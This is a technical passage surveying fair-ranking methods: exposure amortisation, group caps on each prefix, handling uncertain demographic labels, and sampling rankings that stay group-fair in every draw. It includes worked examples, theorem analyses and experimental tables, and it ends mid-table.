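For a more realistic test, Biega and colleagues used Airbnb apartments in Boston (3,944 listings), Geneva (1,728) and Hong Kong (4,529), with guests' ratings as relevance scores. They first repeated one ranking 20,000 times in the singular model. With θ = 0, unfairness stayed limited and came close to zero about once every n rankings, where n is the number of listings. The ratings were so similar that each apartment got roughly one turn at the top per cycle. A Hong Kong host who needs the income would therefore wait about 4,500 searches between turns.

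Under some of the stricter thresholds, unfairness eventually began to grow steadily. The cause was the shortlist of 100 candidates, which in the singular model held the most relevant apartment and the 99 with the largest claims. If none of the 99 was relevant enough for the top place, the most relevant apartment stayed there. One of the Boston runs got stuck this way and did not begin to vary again until around the 17,000th ranking.

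Attention was easier to balance in a second test, where the rankings rotated among seven criteria, such as cleanliness and location. Different apartments did well on different criteria, and there were more ties at the top, so balancing worked very well even at θ = 1. The geometric model also helped, partly because a threshold on the top five places is easier to meet than one on the top place alone.

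Quality often fell by less than the threshold allowed. In Boston, NDCG stayed at 1 while the program rotated the apartments tied at the top. NDCG then fell as the program moved less relevant ones up, and periodically returned to 1.

In *Privacy-Preserving Fair Item Ranking*, Sun, Pentyala and colleagues (2023) applied the same program to music, book and film recommendations, with 100 items per list and θ = 0.8. NDCG stayed between 0.8 and 1 on all three datasets, and reordering a list took about 0.67 seconds on an ordinary computer. They also developed a version in which each user's device solves the program, so no central server sees anyone's preferences. The device receives the running totals with random noise added. More noise increased unfairness, but NDCG still met the threshold because the device checks it against the user's own exact scores.

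How soon attention evens out depends on how often the same people reappear. Biega and colleagues also tested their method on about 20,000 queries to StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, where they ranked users who had written answers. Most of these users appeared in few rankings, so they had few chances to make up a shortfall in attention.

### Fairness in every ranking or in the total

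The ten-employer example showed that requiring equal exposure within each query can be wasteful. In *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance*, Do and colleagues prove a broader result that also covers merit-proportional exposure.

In their example, each of ten users sees one item. Each user has a different favourite, with a relevance of 1, and the other nine items have a relevance of 1/9 each. All the items have the same total relevance, so showing every user their favourite satisfies both rules in the aggregate and gives each user a utility of 1.

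Equal exposure within each user's ranking lowers this utility to

1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 1/9 = 0.2.

Every item's total exposure stays at 1. With d + 1 users and d + 1 items, and a relevance of 1/d for the items that aren't favourites, utility falls to 2/(d + 1), which approaches zero as d grows.

Merit-proportional exposure does less damage. In each user's ranking, the favourite is as relevant as the other nine items combined, so it gets half the exposure and each of the others gets 1/18. Utility is 1/2 + 9 × 1/18 × 1/9 = 0.56, and again every item's total exposure is unchanged. The general formula is 1/2 + 1/(2d). (The paper gives 1/2 + 1/d, but the probabilities behind that figure add up to more than 1.)

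The example supports judging fairness on totals, as Biega and colleagues do. But Do and colleagues also prove that making totals proportional to merit can be wasteful. In a smaller example of this, three users each see one item, and each has a different favourite with a relevance of 1. Item 1, the first user's favourite, also has a relevance of 0.5 to the other two users. All other relevance scores are zero.

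Showing each user their favourite item gives a total utility of 3 and equal exposure for the items. But the items' total relevance is 2, 1 and 1, so the proportional rule gives item 1 an exposure of 1.5 and the others 0.75 each. The second and third users must then see item 1 a quarter of the time, and total utility falls to 2.75. The rule makes users worse off and exposure less equal because item 1 is the second choice of the other two users. As the number of users and items in this pattern grows, the loss approaches one sixth of the original utility, the limit that Do and colleagues derive.

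They found the same problem in data from the music service Last.fm. Their alternative maximises a sum of users' and items' utilities in which gains for the worst-off count most. One of its rankings was better for both users and the least exposed artists than a merit-proportional ranking.

### Keeping exposure on target

Targets for total exposure can come from sources other than relevance, such as a company's promise to give its content partners fixed shares of the top place. *FARE* (Chinta, Tran and Katukuri, 2026), a method developed at JPMorganChase for ordering financial content, tracks each category's share of top places so far. It raises the predicted click rates of categories that are behind their targets and lowers those of categories that are ahead. The adjustment is larger when the prediction is uncertain, because departing from a doubtful prediction should lose fewer clicks. It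 also grows as the deadline approaches.

Their error measure is the sum of the absolute differences between the categories' actual and target shares. It is Biega and colleagues' unfairness measure in the singular model, divided by the number of rankings, with fixed targets in place of relevance. The table shows the results for five synthetic categories, each with a target of 20%.

| Method | Error | Estimated click loss |
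|---|---|---|
| Rank by predicted clicks | 0.247 | 0 |
| Always put the category furthest behind on top | 0.000 | 11.7% |
| Move categories over their quota to the bottom | 0.073 | 9.9% |
| FARE's gradual adjustment | 0.024 | 2.6% |

Gradual adjustment removed 90% of the error while losing less than a quarter of the utility lost by removing all of it. On logs from a short-video app, it reduced the error from 0.122 to 0.010 with a click loss of 0.19%. But the categories there already had between 15% and 23% of the top places, so there was less to correct. When the researchers counted all five places with logarithmic weights, the error on the same logs fell by 50% instead of 92%. The click losses are estimates from the prediction model, since no real users saw the reordered lists.

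### What a total can hide

Adding up exposure counts all of it as equally valuable. In the apartment example, red and blue take turns at the top. If the searches alternate between evenings, when people book, and mornings, when they only browse, red will get the top place in every evening search among the first ten, even though the totals look balanced.

In *Beyond Exposure*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) multiply each item's exposure by the income that a unit of exposure brings at that moment, and require accumulated income to be proportional to relevance. They simulated 10,000 rankings with income patterns from advertising and shopping logs. Their method had the lowest income unfairness of those compared, with competitive NDCG. However, it assumes that the value of exposure at each moment is known, and the simulation assigned the income patterns to documents arbitrarily.

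People may not get what they want from a platform even when their total exposure is fair. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026) studies services that recommend users to one another and argues that meeting an exposure target doesn't necessarily keep users active, because fair exposure helps only if it matches what each user needs to stay.

Gaps in different categories can also cancel out. Taturyan and colleagues simulated a job site with 8,000 users and 300 offers, and compared how well the rankings served women and men. The two groups had the same true interests, but the training data left out some of women's interest in managerial jobs and some of men's interest in administrative jobs. As the share of missing records rose, the rankings served women worse on managerial offers and men worse on administrative ones. The overall gap stayed near zero, so a rule requiring equal overall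 utility changed nothing.

A rule for each category is stricter. Overall utility is the sum of the utilities from all categories, so closing the gap in every category also closes the overall gap, but the overall gap can be zero when gaps in different categories cancel out. In the simulation, the stricter rule closed the gaps but lowered utility for both groups, because the method could only mix existing rankings and had to move towards random order to make the groups equal. Taturyan and colleagues therefore added a target level of utility for each category, so that the method couldn't achieve equality just by serving everyone badly. On film ratings, with targets at 90% of the original level, this version narrowed the gap between women and men in all six genres and changed each genre's utility by less than 10%.

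A similar problem arises on the supply side, with the sellers or publishers whose items a site recommends. Suppose there are two groups of two sellers, and each seller has an exposure of 1.5 in one group and 0.5 in the other. If each group instead had one seller with 1.5 and one with 0.5, the groups would have equal total exposure, but any index of overall inequality would stay the same.

In *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) measure exposure inequality with an index that splits exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them. They calculated it for ten recommendation methods on data about video games, beer and Amazon products, using logarithmic weights and adding up exposure over all users. Methods with similar total inequality sometimes differed sharply in how much of it lay between groups. The index has a setting that shifts its emphasis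 from the least exposed suppliers to the most exposed, and changes to this setting repeatedly reversed which of two methods looked fairer.

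## Weighted caps on each prefix when group labels are uncertain

Attention evens out over many rankings only if the same people keep appearing in them. A cap on each prefix restricts each list separately, so it also works for one-time searches. But the cap requires knowing which group each person belongs to. Hiring sites often have to guess, and a cap based on guesses can leave a list less balanced than no cap would.

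### Count caps and overlapping groups

In *Ranking with Fairness Constraints*, Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi (2017) asked how hard it is to find the ranking with the highest utility when every prefix has a cap on the number of items from each group. The system picks n of m items and puts them in order. The equal-representation rule for men and women is one example of such caps. Utility can be DCG or any similar measure under which more relevant items gain more from a higher position.

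If no item belongs to more than one group, a greedy method finds the best ranking. It fills the places from the top, each time taking the most relevant remaining item that doesn't break a cap. For the six job applicants, it produces the alternating list under the equal-representation rule.

This works because repeated swaps can turn the best list that obeys the caps into the greedy list without lowering utility. At the first place where the two lists differ, the greedy method chose the most relevant item allowed, so the best list has that item further down or not at all. Moving it up in exchange for the less relevant item cannot lower utility. The caps still hold because each group's members are already in order of relevance, so no other member of the item's group lies between the two places.

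Count caps are also linear constraints, so linear programming can handle them. Under equal exposure, the best solution is usually a mixture of orderings. Celis and colleagues prove that with count caps and disjoint groups, at least one of the best solutions is a single ordering.

The greedy method can fail when a cap limits position weight instead of the number of people. Suppose neither men nor women may have a total weight of more than 1.75 in the list of six. The method puts men in the first two places, for a total of 1.631, and women in the next three. Only a man is left for the last place, and adding him would raise the men's total to 1.987. Yet the order man, woman, woman, woman, man, man satisfies the cap.

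Overlapping groups are harder to handle, even with count caps. Let Δ be the largest number of groups that any item belongs to, so Δ is 3 if everyone has a gender, an age group and an ethnicity. When Δ is 3 or more, just deciding whether any ranking obeys the caps is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases. The proof starts from a known hard problem, choosing n sets from a collection of three-element sets so that no two share an element. Each set becomes an item and each element becomes a group with a cap of one, so a valid ranking of n items solves the original problem. Celis and colleagues left the case of Δ = 2 open.

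An exact solution remains practical if there are few distinct combinations of groups. Within each combination, the most relevant items always come first, so a program only has to track how many items from each it has placed. For 25 places, this gives about 24,000 cases with four combinations and 14 million with eight. This method doesn't work for weighted caps, because they depend on which places a group's members hold, and the counts don't record that.

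For larger problems, Celis and colleagues offer a fast approximation in two steps:

1. Go through all pairs of an item and a place, from the most valuable to the least, and accept each pair that breaks no cap. This may leave some places empty.
2. Fill the empty places with other items that obey the caps among themselves.

Each pair accepted in the first step rules out at most Δ + 2 pairs of the best solution: one with the same item, one with the same place and one for each of the item's groups. The result therefore has at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the best utility, or a fifth when Δ is 3. Each step obeys the caps on its own, so the combined list reaches at most twice each cap. In general, no fast method can improve the utility factor much unless all NP-hard problems of this kind can be solved quickly.

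A cap of one half has no effect if it can be exceeded twofold, as Celis and colleagues acknowledge. The guarantee also requires that, at every position, at least n items belong only to groups whose caps rise there. They expect this to hold in practice because search engines have many items to choose from. But the equal-representation rule caps each group at half of the first k positions, rounded up, so the caps rise only at odd positions. If every candidate is either a man or a woman, none qualifies at the second position, however many candidates there are.

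Caps on separate blocks of the list are a simpler substitute for prefix caps. *Sampling Individually-Fair Rankings that are Always Group Fair* (2023) proves that suitable block caps keep every prefix within one item of its original cap.

### Capping position weight

Mehrotra and Vishnoi set a cap, U_k, on each group's total position weight in every prefix. A natural choice for two groups is half the total weight of the prefix. The table applies this cap to the six applicants.

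| First k places | Total weight | Half-share cap | Men's share in M W M W M W | Larger group's share in M W W M W M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1.631 | 0.815 | 61% | 61% |
| 3 | 2.131 | 1.065 | 70% | 53% |
| 4 | 2.562 | 1.281 | 59% | 56% |
| 5 | 2.948 | 1.474 | 64% | 51% |
| 6 | 3.305 | 1.652 | 57% | 54% |

No single list can satisfy the half-share cap exactly. Whoever comes first has all the weight of the first prefix, which is twice the cap, and some group always has at least 61% of the weight of the first two places. A workable rule for single lists must therefore permit some excess over the cap, called slack, with most of it near the top.

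The last column shows how much better a single list can do after that if each place goes to the group with less weight so far. Both lists obey the count cap, but after three places men have 70% of the weight in the alternating list, while neither group has more than 53% in the other. The better-balanced list loses 0.28% of utility, compared with 0.16% for the alternating one.

The alternating list is the most unequal outcome that the count cap permits at every prefix. With 25 places, the leading group's share of position weight falls to 55%. A count cap therefore already limits position weight fairly well in a long list, and a weighted cap has most of its effect in the first few places.

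### Why guessed labels cause trouble

Laws or social norms may prevent a site from asking about race or gender, and people may decline to answer. One common substitute in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which estimates a person's race from their surname and address using census data. Lenders and health insurers use it.

In *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021) tested how a re-ranking method developed at LinkedIn performs with inferred group labels. They measured the error rates of five inference algorithms, using North Carolina voter records for four of them and photographs of faces for the fifth. The algorithms tended to misclassify members of minorities as White. With these error rates, the supposedly fair rankings could be much closer to the original unfair ranking than to the one based on true labels. The re-ranking also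 disadvantaged some groups that had not been disadvantaged before. Ghosh and colleagues advise developers against using inferred labels for fair ranking unless the inferences are extremely accurate.

Mehrotra and Vishnoi show mathematically that the most obvious approach, giving each candidate the more likely label, can produce an unbalanced ranking. Suppose half of a site's best candidates are certainly women, and each of the others has a 51% chance of being a man. The site labels all the uncertain candidates as men and alternates the two groups. The labels are evenly split, but about 75% of the people on the list are women, because nearly half of those labeled as men are women too.

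Drawing a random label for each person according to the probabilities doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a site has 2,500 excellent candidates, each with a 2% chance of being a man, and some less relevant candidates who are certainly men. The draw labels about 50 of the excellent candidates as men. A method that maximises utility then fills the men's places from these 50 instead of from the candidates who are certainly men. But the random labels add no information, so each of the 50 is still 98% likely to be a woman.

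### Using the probabilities directly

Mehrotra and Vishnoi instead put the probabilities in the constraint. In their model, item i belongs to group g with a known probability q_ig, independently of other items' memberships. They take the relevance scores as given.

When a site has added errors to the labels on purpose to protect privacy, both assumptions hold exactly. Suppose a pool has 200 women and 800 men, and the site flips each person's label with 10% probability. On average, 180 women keep the label "woman" and 80 men get it, so a person with this label has a 69% probability of being a woman. In other cases, q_ig has to come from census data or from a classifier whose confidence scores match how often it is right, and the independence assumption may also fail.

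With X_ij again marking whether item i goes to position j, the program is

maximise the sum over all i and j of r_i × v_j × X_ij

subject to these conditions:

- every position holds one item, and no item holds more than one position
- for every group g and every k, the sum of q_ig × X_ij over all items and the first k positions is at most U_kg × (1 + s_k)

The sum in the second condition is the expected number of group members in the prefix, U_kg is the cap, and s_k is the slack. For a weighted cap, each term is multiplied by v_j, so the sum becomes the group's expected position weight.

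The slack has to be larger for shorter prefixes. If each person is equally likely to belong to either of two groups, independently of the others, the first two people belong to the same group half the time, whatever the order. That group then has twice as many people as equal representation allows, so no ranking can keep the excess below this level more than half the time. In longer prefixes, chance deviations become smaller relative to the cap, roughly in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the prefix length.

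Removing the slack altogether could leave the list with no utility. Suppose the only relevant candidate is certainly a man, and every other candidate is equally likely to be a man or a woman. If he is ranked at any position k, the expected number of men in the top k is (k + 1)/2, which exceeds a cap of k/2 by only 1/2. A strict cap on expected counts would still exclude him, leaving no relevant candidates in the list.

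### Four theorems

The main theorem concerns count caps. It uses the quantity

γ_k = 12 × ln(2np/δ)/√U_k,

where n is the number of places, p the number of groups, δ the permitted probability of failure and U_k the smallest cap at position k. A constant c, which must be greater than 1, sets the slack in the program to s_k = (c − √c/2) × γ_k. (The paper prints this slack without multiplying it by c, but the proof needs the factor.)

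With c = 4, the slack is 3γ_k. The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the program's best ranking exceeds no cap by more than a proportion of 4γ_k. Its utility is also at least as high as that of any ranking that, with the same probability, exceeds no cap by more than a proportion of 2γ_k.

The proof uses the fact that a sum of independent yes-or-no outcomes is rarely far from its average. If the expected number of group members is within 3γ_k of the cap, the actual number will very probably be within 4γ_k. The failure probabilities for all groups and prefixes add up to at most δ. The second half of the proof concerns any ranking that usually stays within 2γ_k of the cap. Its expected numbers must be within 3γ_k, or it would usually break the 2γ_k limit. The program therefore allows this ranking, so the program's best solution must be at least as useful.

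| Theorem | Result | Type of cap |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | The program's best ranking nearly meets the caps and has high utility | count |
| 4.2 | No method can guarantee much less slack | count |
| 4.3 | A fast method approximates the best ranking | count |
| 8.1 | The program's best ranking nearly meets the caps and has high utility | weighted |

Theorem 4.2 gives a lower limit on the slack for any method. In the proof, everyone has the same probability of belonging to a group, so the number of members on the list will sometimes be too high by chance. For four groups with equal caps, 25 places and a failure probability of 10%, no method can guarantee an excess below 27% at the last place. This limit and the slack in Theorem 4.1 both shrink in proportion to 1/√U_k, so Mehrotra and Vishnoi call their guarantee optimal up to logarithmic factors. In this example, however, γ_k is 36.5, or 3,650%,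 which is 135 times the lower limit.

Even checking whether the program has a solution is NP-hard, so Theorem 4.3 gives a fast method that first lets the entries of X be fractions and solves the resulting linear program. The method then writes the fractional solution as a Birkhoff-von Neumann mixture of orderings and merges them step by step into a single list, using random choices that keep the group totals close to those of the fractional solution. Drawing one ordering from the mixture would not guarantee this, because the mixture might consist of one list with all the men on top and one with all the women on top.

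The utility guarantee for this method has the form

(1 − 1/d) × V − a term that grows like √(dn),

where V is the utility of the comparison ranking and d > 2 is a constant. A larger d reduces the proportional loss but increases the subtracted term and the possible excess over the caps. For long lists the subtracted term becomes unimportant. With 25 places and logarithmic weights, however, V is at most 8.13, while √(dn) is already 15.8 for d = 10, before any constants or logarithms. The guarantee is then compatible with a list of no value at all.

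### Testing the theorem for weighted caps

Theorem 8.1 is the only one of the four that covers weighted caps. It assumes that U_k is at least ψk for some constant ψ > 0, and it uses

γ_k = (1/ψ) × ln(2np/δ)/√U_k.

Logarithmic weights don't fit this assumption well. The total weight of a prefix grows more slowly than k, so ψ has to shrink as the list gets longer. Mehrotra and Vishnoi give no numerical example, but their formula is easy to evaluate. For 25 places, the total weight is 8.13 and the half-share cap is 4.07, which makes ψ at most 0.163. With two groups and δ = 0.1, the last position has

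γ_25 = (1/0.163) × ln(1,000)/√4.07 ≈ 21.

The theorem therefore allows an excess of about 2,100%, even with c close to 1. Since a group that takes every place exceeds a half-share cap by only 100%, the bound rules out nothing. It would start to rule something out only at about 50 million places. The count-cap theorem, with γ_25 = 23, also rules out nothing here and becomes informative only on lists of more than 60,000 places.

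Much of the problem comes from the step of the proof that bounds chance deviations. It treats each place as if it could contribute a full unit of weight, for a total of k over k places, but place j can contribute only v_j. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for sums of independent quantities with limited ranges, allows k to be replaced by the sum of v_j², which is 3.36 for 25 places.

The following calculation is not in the paper. Suppose a ranking's expected group weights obey the half-share caps exactly. With the same logarithmic factor as before, the possible excess at the last place is

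√(3.36 × ln(1,000)/2)/4.07 ≈ 0.84.

| Bound at the 25th place | Count cap | Weighted cap |
|---|---|---|
| Mehrotra and Vishnoi's theorems | 2,300% | 2,100% |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 74% | 84% |

With an excess of 84%, a group can still have 92% of the weight instead of 50%, and for the first 17 places the improved bound also rules out nothing. The bound is weak partly because it covers both groups and all 25 prefixes at once, but also because the labels are uncertain. If every label is a coin toss, a group's share of the weight typically differs from 50% by 11 percentage points.

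Weighted caps are harder to guarantee than count caps because a few people near the top carry more of the total weight. By this calculation, a group's share of 25 places with logarithmic weights is as uncertain as its share of about 20 equally weighted places. The difference is much greater when attention falls more steeply. If each place gets half the attention of the one above, even an endless list is as uncertain as three equally weighted places, and a group's share typically varies by 29 percentage points.

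### Simulations with guessed labels

In their main experiments, Mehrotra and Vishnoi ranked 25 of 500 items and compared their method with several others. Three of these treated each item's most likely label as true: the greedy method of Celis and colleagues, the linear program of Singh and Joachims with count caps, and a method from LinkedIn. Another, designed for choosing an unordered set, used the label probabilities but limited only the total number of items from each group.

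All these experiments impose count caps. Position weights affect only the utility and the fairness score. The score compares the number of people from each group in the first 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 places, and gives the shorter prefixes more weight per person. A balanced list scores 1, a list from a single group scores 0, and a 60:40 split in every one of these prefixes scores 0.80. Because the score is computed only at every fifth place, the order of the first five people does not affect it, although logarithmic weights give the first place 2.6 times as much attention as the fifth. The experiments in the appendix vary the score, the caps, the errors and the number of groups, but none imposes a weighted cap.

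The first test used synthetic data in which the minority label was wrong more often than the majority label. Of the people labeled as minority, 40% belonged to the majority, while 10% of those labeled as majority belonged to the minority.

| Method | Best fairness score, artificial data |
|---|---|
| Using the probabilities for every prefix | 0.81 |
| Using the probabilities for the whole set only | 0.79 |
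| No fairness constraint | 0.75 |
| Using the most likely labels, with strict caps | at most 0.68 |

Using the most likely labels was worse than having no constraint, largely because of the error rates. If half the places go to people with each label, the true minority share is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%, which gives a score of 0.70 even before chance deviations. The new method kept at least 98% of the maximum possible utility.

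The second test used Google image results for 41 occupations in which more than 80% of the pictures showed the same gender. The aim was to balance pictures that fit the stereotype with pictures that didn't. The new method again scored about 0.81, compared with at most 0.77 for the methods that used the most likely labels. The probabilities came from a face classifier and were quite inaccurate. Among pictures given a 25% to 50% chance of showing a man, more than 75% did.

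In the third test, the method had to balance four groups of chess players, using probabilities of race and gender estimated from their names. It scored 0.67, against 0.61 for the methods that used the most likely labels, and all of these beat the unconstrained ranking. At a given level of fairness, all methods had similar utility. The probabilities were also poor, since only 31% of the players rated more than 75% likely to be non-White men actually were.

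A method given the true labels scored above 0.99 in all three tests, so much of the imbalance remained under the new method. Guessing the labels could also reduce utility. The new method's utility was at most 2% lower than that of the method with true labels on the artificial data, 10% lower on the images and 4% lower on the chess players.

Knowing the probabilities helps most when error rates differ between groups. In a variant of the artificial data where the groups' error rates were 20 percentage points apart, the new method's fairness score was 12% higher than those of two methods using the most likely labels. The advantage fell to 4% at 10 points and disappeared at 5. In another experiment, Mehrotra and Vishnoi randomly flipped some of the images' true labels. Their method was slightly less fair than the others with no flips, because of its slack, but fairer than all of them at error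 rates of 10% or more.

Longer lists were also easier to balance, as the theory predicts. On the artificial data, the best score rose from 0.76 with 10 places to 0.85 with 30. But these results don't test the theorem's guarantees, because the experiments replaced its γ_k with a much smaller value, 1/(20√U_k). At the 25th place under a half-share cap, the smaller value is 1.4%, compared with 2,300% for the theorem's. The method's success in the simulations is evidence for this unproven rule of thumb.

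Simulated errors in group labels may also be less harmful than real ones. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) notes that researchers often simulate missing information by deleting known labels, which can misrepresent the bias. People who decline to state their race or gender may differ systematically from those who answer, so probabilities estimated from people who answer may be wrong for those who don't.

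### Measuring balance without individual labels

A site can sometimes estimate a group's share of a list more reliably than any one person's label. Suppose a classifier recognises 80% of women and mistakes 10% of men for women. If it labels 45% of a list as women, the true share is probably

(45% − 10%)/(80% − 10%) = 50%.

This correction works only if the classifier makes the same errors on the list as on the data used to measure its error rates. It often doesn't, because search results are a special selection. Mehrotra and Vishnoi had this problem with the images because they adjusted the classifier's probabilities on all 96 occupations in the dataset but used them only for the 41 most stereotyped ones.

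In *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness*, Jaenich, Moreo and colleagues (2025) propose running the same query on a separate collection of items with known labels, then using the classifier's errors on those results to calculate the correction for the unlabelled list. They tested this method on 6.5 million Wikipedia articles and 97 queries, with 10,000 labelled articles for the corrections. The fairness measure compared a group's share of the first 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 results with its share of all relevant articles, giving less weight to the longer prefixes.

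| Attribute of the article | Average error from counting predicted labels | Average error with the best correction |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.013 | 0.012 |
| Gender | 0.014 | 0.011 |
| Age of topic | 0.025 | 0.017 |

These figures are for two groups per attribute, where the improvements over simple counting were not statistically significant. With more than two groups, the best correction was significantly more accurate than counting for all three attributes. Jaenich and colleagues estimate shares without reordering the list, so a site could use their method to check a ranking but would need another method to repair it. The shortest prefix in their measure has 50 places, while weighted caps matter most in the first few.

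Another option is to randomise the order without using group labels, as *Fairness in Ranking* (2024) does, so that label errors can't affect the ranking. In the paper's numerical tests, this approach improved on two methods that require labels, one of them from LinkedIn, and its NDCG was competitive. However, a system without labels can't cap a particular group.

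## Rankings that are fair every time they are drawn

A system that has the group labels can combine randomisation with limits on each group. But if the limits hold only on average, single lists can still be badly skewed. Suppose a hiring site fills each of ten places by tossing a coin to choose between a man and a woman. The lists average five of each, but only a quarter of them have exactly that split, and in a third of them one group holds seven places or more. With this method, a group's count in the first k places typically differs from its average by √k/2, which is 1.6 for ten places.

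An employer with one vacancy may look at only one list, so balance across other searches doesn't help the people that list leaves out. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) notes that hiring tools return an ordered shortlist instead of a separate decision on each candidate. The four-fifths rule, an American guideline for detecting discrimination, can also be strict for short lists. Under this rule, the selection rate of one group should be at least 80% of another's. If equal numbers of men and women apply, a top ten with six men and four women has a ratio of 67%. Only an even split passes, so three quarters of the coin-toss lists would fail.

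A single fixed list has a different drawback. Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis (2022) point out in *Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings* that companies using the same recruitment system would all see the same people at the top. *Towards FairRAG* (2026) sets up both kinds of ranker to choose the documents that a language model reads. One draws random orders that favour relevant documents, and the other fills each top-k list with about equal numbers of documents labelled male and female.

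### Limits for groups and chances for individuals

*Sampling Individually-Fair Rankings that are Always Group Fair*, by Gorantla, Mehrotra, Deshpande and Louis, combines randomisation with limits that hold in every list. The method divides the list into blocks, such as pages of search results, and imposes two kinds of rule:

- In every list drawn, each block has a minimum and a maximum number of members from each group.
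- Over all draws, each candidate has a minimum probability of appearing in each block.

*Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* proposed minimum probabilities that reflect uncertainty about relevance. If a candidate has a 30% chance of truly being among the ten best, she should appear in the first ten places in at least 30% of the lists. Two people with nearly equal scores then get nearly equal chances. Group limits alone don't achieve this, because the best list under such limits always ranks the higher-scoring of two group members above the other, even if the difference in their scores is only an estimation error.

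*Maxmin-Fair Ranking* (2021), by García-Soriano and Bonchi, also draws only rankings that meet group limits, but it randomises to make the worst-off individual as well off as possible. The newer method maximises utility and treats individuals' chances as constraints.

### Why the ordinary decomposition fails

An obvious approach is to add both kinds of rule to the linear program for the placement matrix and then split the solution into orderings. The following example, adapted from the paper, shows what goes wrong. Two women, W1 and W2, have relevance scores of 0.8 and 0.5, and two men, M1 and M2, have 0.7 and 0.6. The first two places must go to one woman and one man. Each candidate must be in the first two places at least half the time, and M2 must always be in the first three. The linear program finds this placement matrix:

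| Candidate | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| M1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| M2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| W2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

On average, the first two places hold one woman and one man, as the group rule requires. But if W1 comes first, M1 must come fourth, so the order must be W1, W2, M2, M1. If M1 comes first, the order must be M1, M2, W1, W2. Only these two lists can produce the matrix, and both break the rule.

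The group limits add new corners to the solid of placement matrices. Some of these corners are mixtures of orderings that break the limits, and the linear program can return one of them as its solution. Even finding the decomposition that breaks the limits least often is NP-hard.

### Assigning people to blocks first

Gorantla, Mehrotra and colleagues avoid the problem by deciding who goes in each block before deciding the order:

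1. Solve the linear program with the group limits applied to average counts. This gives a placement matrix.
2. For each candidate, add up the probabilities within each block. The result is a smaller table with one column per block.
3. Split this table into a mixture of assignments of people to blocks, each of which meets the group limits.
4. Turn each assignment into a list by sorting the people in each block by relevance.
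5. Draw one of the lists, using the probabilities from step 3.

Step 3 always works if the groups don't overlap. The table describes a flow through a network, in which each person passes through their group's quota for a block and then into the block. If all the network's capacities are whole numbers, every corner of the set of possible flows has only whole-number values, so it is an actual assignment that meets the limits. The argument also covers nested groups, such as all women and Black women, but not groups that partly overlap, such as women and Black people.

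Steps 4 and 5 preserve both kinds of fairness because the rules depend only on which block a person is in. In the example, the first two places form one block, and the third and fourth places are each their own block. Step 3 puts W1 and M1 in the top block half the time and M2 and W2 there the other half. The resulting lists are W1, M1, M2, W2 and M2, W2, W1, M1. With logarithmic weights, their average utility is 1.687, which is 1.1% below the linear program's 1.705. The result is not always the best possible, since the lists W1, M2, M1, W2 and M1, W2, M2, W1 also satisfy every rule and lose only 0.2%.

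Like count caps, the block limits ignore position weights. If all the men in an evenly split block of ten score slightly higher than the women, step 4 puts the men in the first five places in every list, and the women get 46% less exposure. With blocks of two, each with the man first, the women would get 20% less exposure over the same ten places.

### The utility guarantee

The method's average utility is at least α times that of the best randomised ranking that satisfies all the rules. For blocks of k places,

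α ≥ (v_1 + v_2 + … + v_k)/(k × v_1).

In other words, α is at least the average weight in the first block divided by the weight of the first place. The proof compares the final lists with the linear program's solution, block by block. The average total relevance of the people in a block, S, is the same for both, because steps 3 to 5 don't change anyone's chance of being in the block.

- The linear program's solution gets at most S × (weight of the block's first place) from the block, since no place in it has a higher weight.
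- The final lists get at least S × (average weight of the block). A random order within the block would give exactly this much, and sorting by relevance can only improve on it.

The ratio of these two amounts is the block's average weight divided by its first weight. With logarithmic weights, this ratio is lowest in the first block, where attention falls most steeply, so the first block's ratio is a lower bound for the whole list. For blocks of two, the ratio is 0.81 at places 1 and 2 and 0.93 at places 3 and 4. Finally, the linear program's solution is at least as useful as the best ranking that satisfies the rules, because that ranking's placement matrix meets all the program's conditions.

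For logarithmic weights, the guarantee α is 0.81 for blocks of two, 0.71 for three, 0.64 for four and 0.45 for ten. Flatter weights improve the guarantee because the method can lose utility only through the order within blocks. α would be 1 if all the places in a block had equal weight, since their order wouldn't matter, and 1/k if only the first of the k places counted.

The bound of 1/k is sometimes exact. Suppose two of four items have a relevance of 1 and the others 0, only the top place counts, and each item must be in the first two places half the time. The best policy always pairs a relevant item with an irrelevant one and puts the relevant one on top. The method may instead put both relevant items in the same block, so half the lists have an irrelevant item on top and utility falls by half. With logarithmic weights, putting both relevant items in the same block would keep 85% of the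 best utility.

A second formula gives a higher bound when scores are similar. For the six job applicants and blocks of two, it guarantees 98.6%, barely more than the worst possible order achieves.

Another theorem covers scores with random errors. If the errors are small compared with the spread of scores, the minimum probabilities nearly determine who belongs in each block. People in the same block then have similar relevance, so their order matters little. The paper estimates a guarantee of at least 95% for scores on a scale of 0 to 100, but this estimate leaves out the constants in the proof. One of the terms to subtract is at least 8/m^(1/4), where m is the number of candidates, so the theorem guarantees nothing for pools of fewer than 4,096 candidates.

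All these bounds measure the loss from drawing valid lists, not the loss from the fairness rules themselves. If strict limits force much less relevant people into the first block, even the best fair ranking may have much lower utility than the sorted list.

### Tests on three datasets

Gorantla, Mehrotra and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and on the datasets of occupation images and chess players that Mehrotra and Vishnoi had used. In the synthetic data, the minority had an average relevance of 0.35, compared with 0.7 for the majority. Each list had two blocks.

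| Dataset | Items | Places | Block size | Guaranteed share of utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 100 | 40 | 20 | 0.35 |
| Occupation images | 100 | 20 | 10 | 0.45 |
| Chess players | 400 | 16 | 8 | 0.49 |

The group limits ranged from equal representation in each block to no limit. Each item's minimum probability was a fraction of its chance of truly belonging in the block.

| Method | Group limits in each list | Individual minimums |
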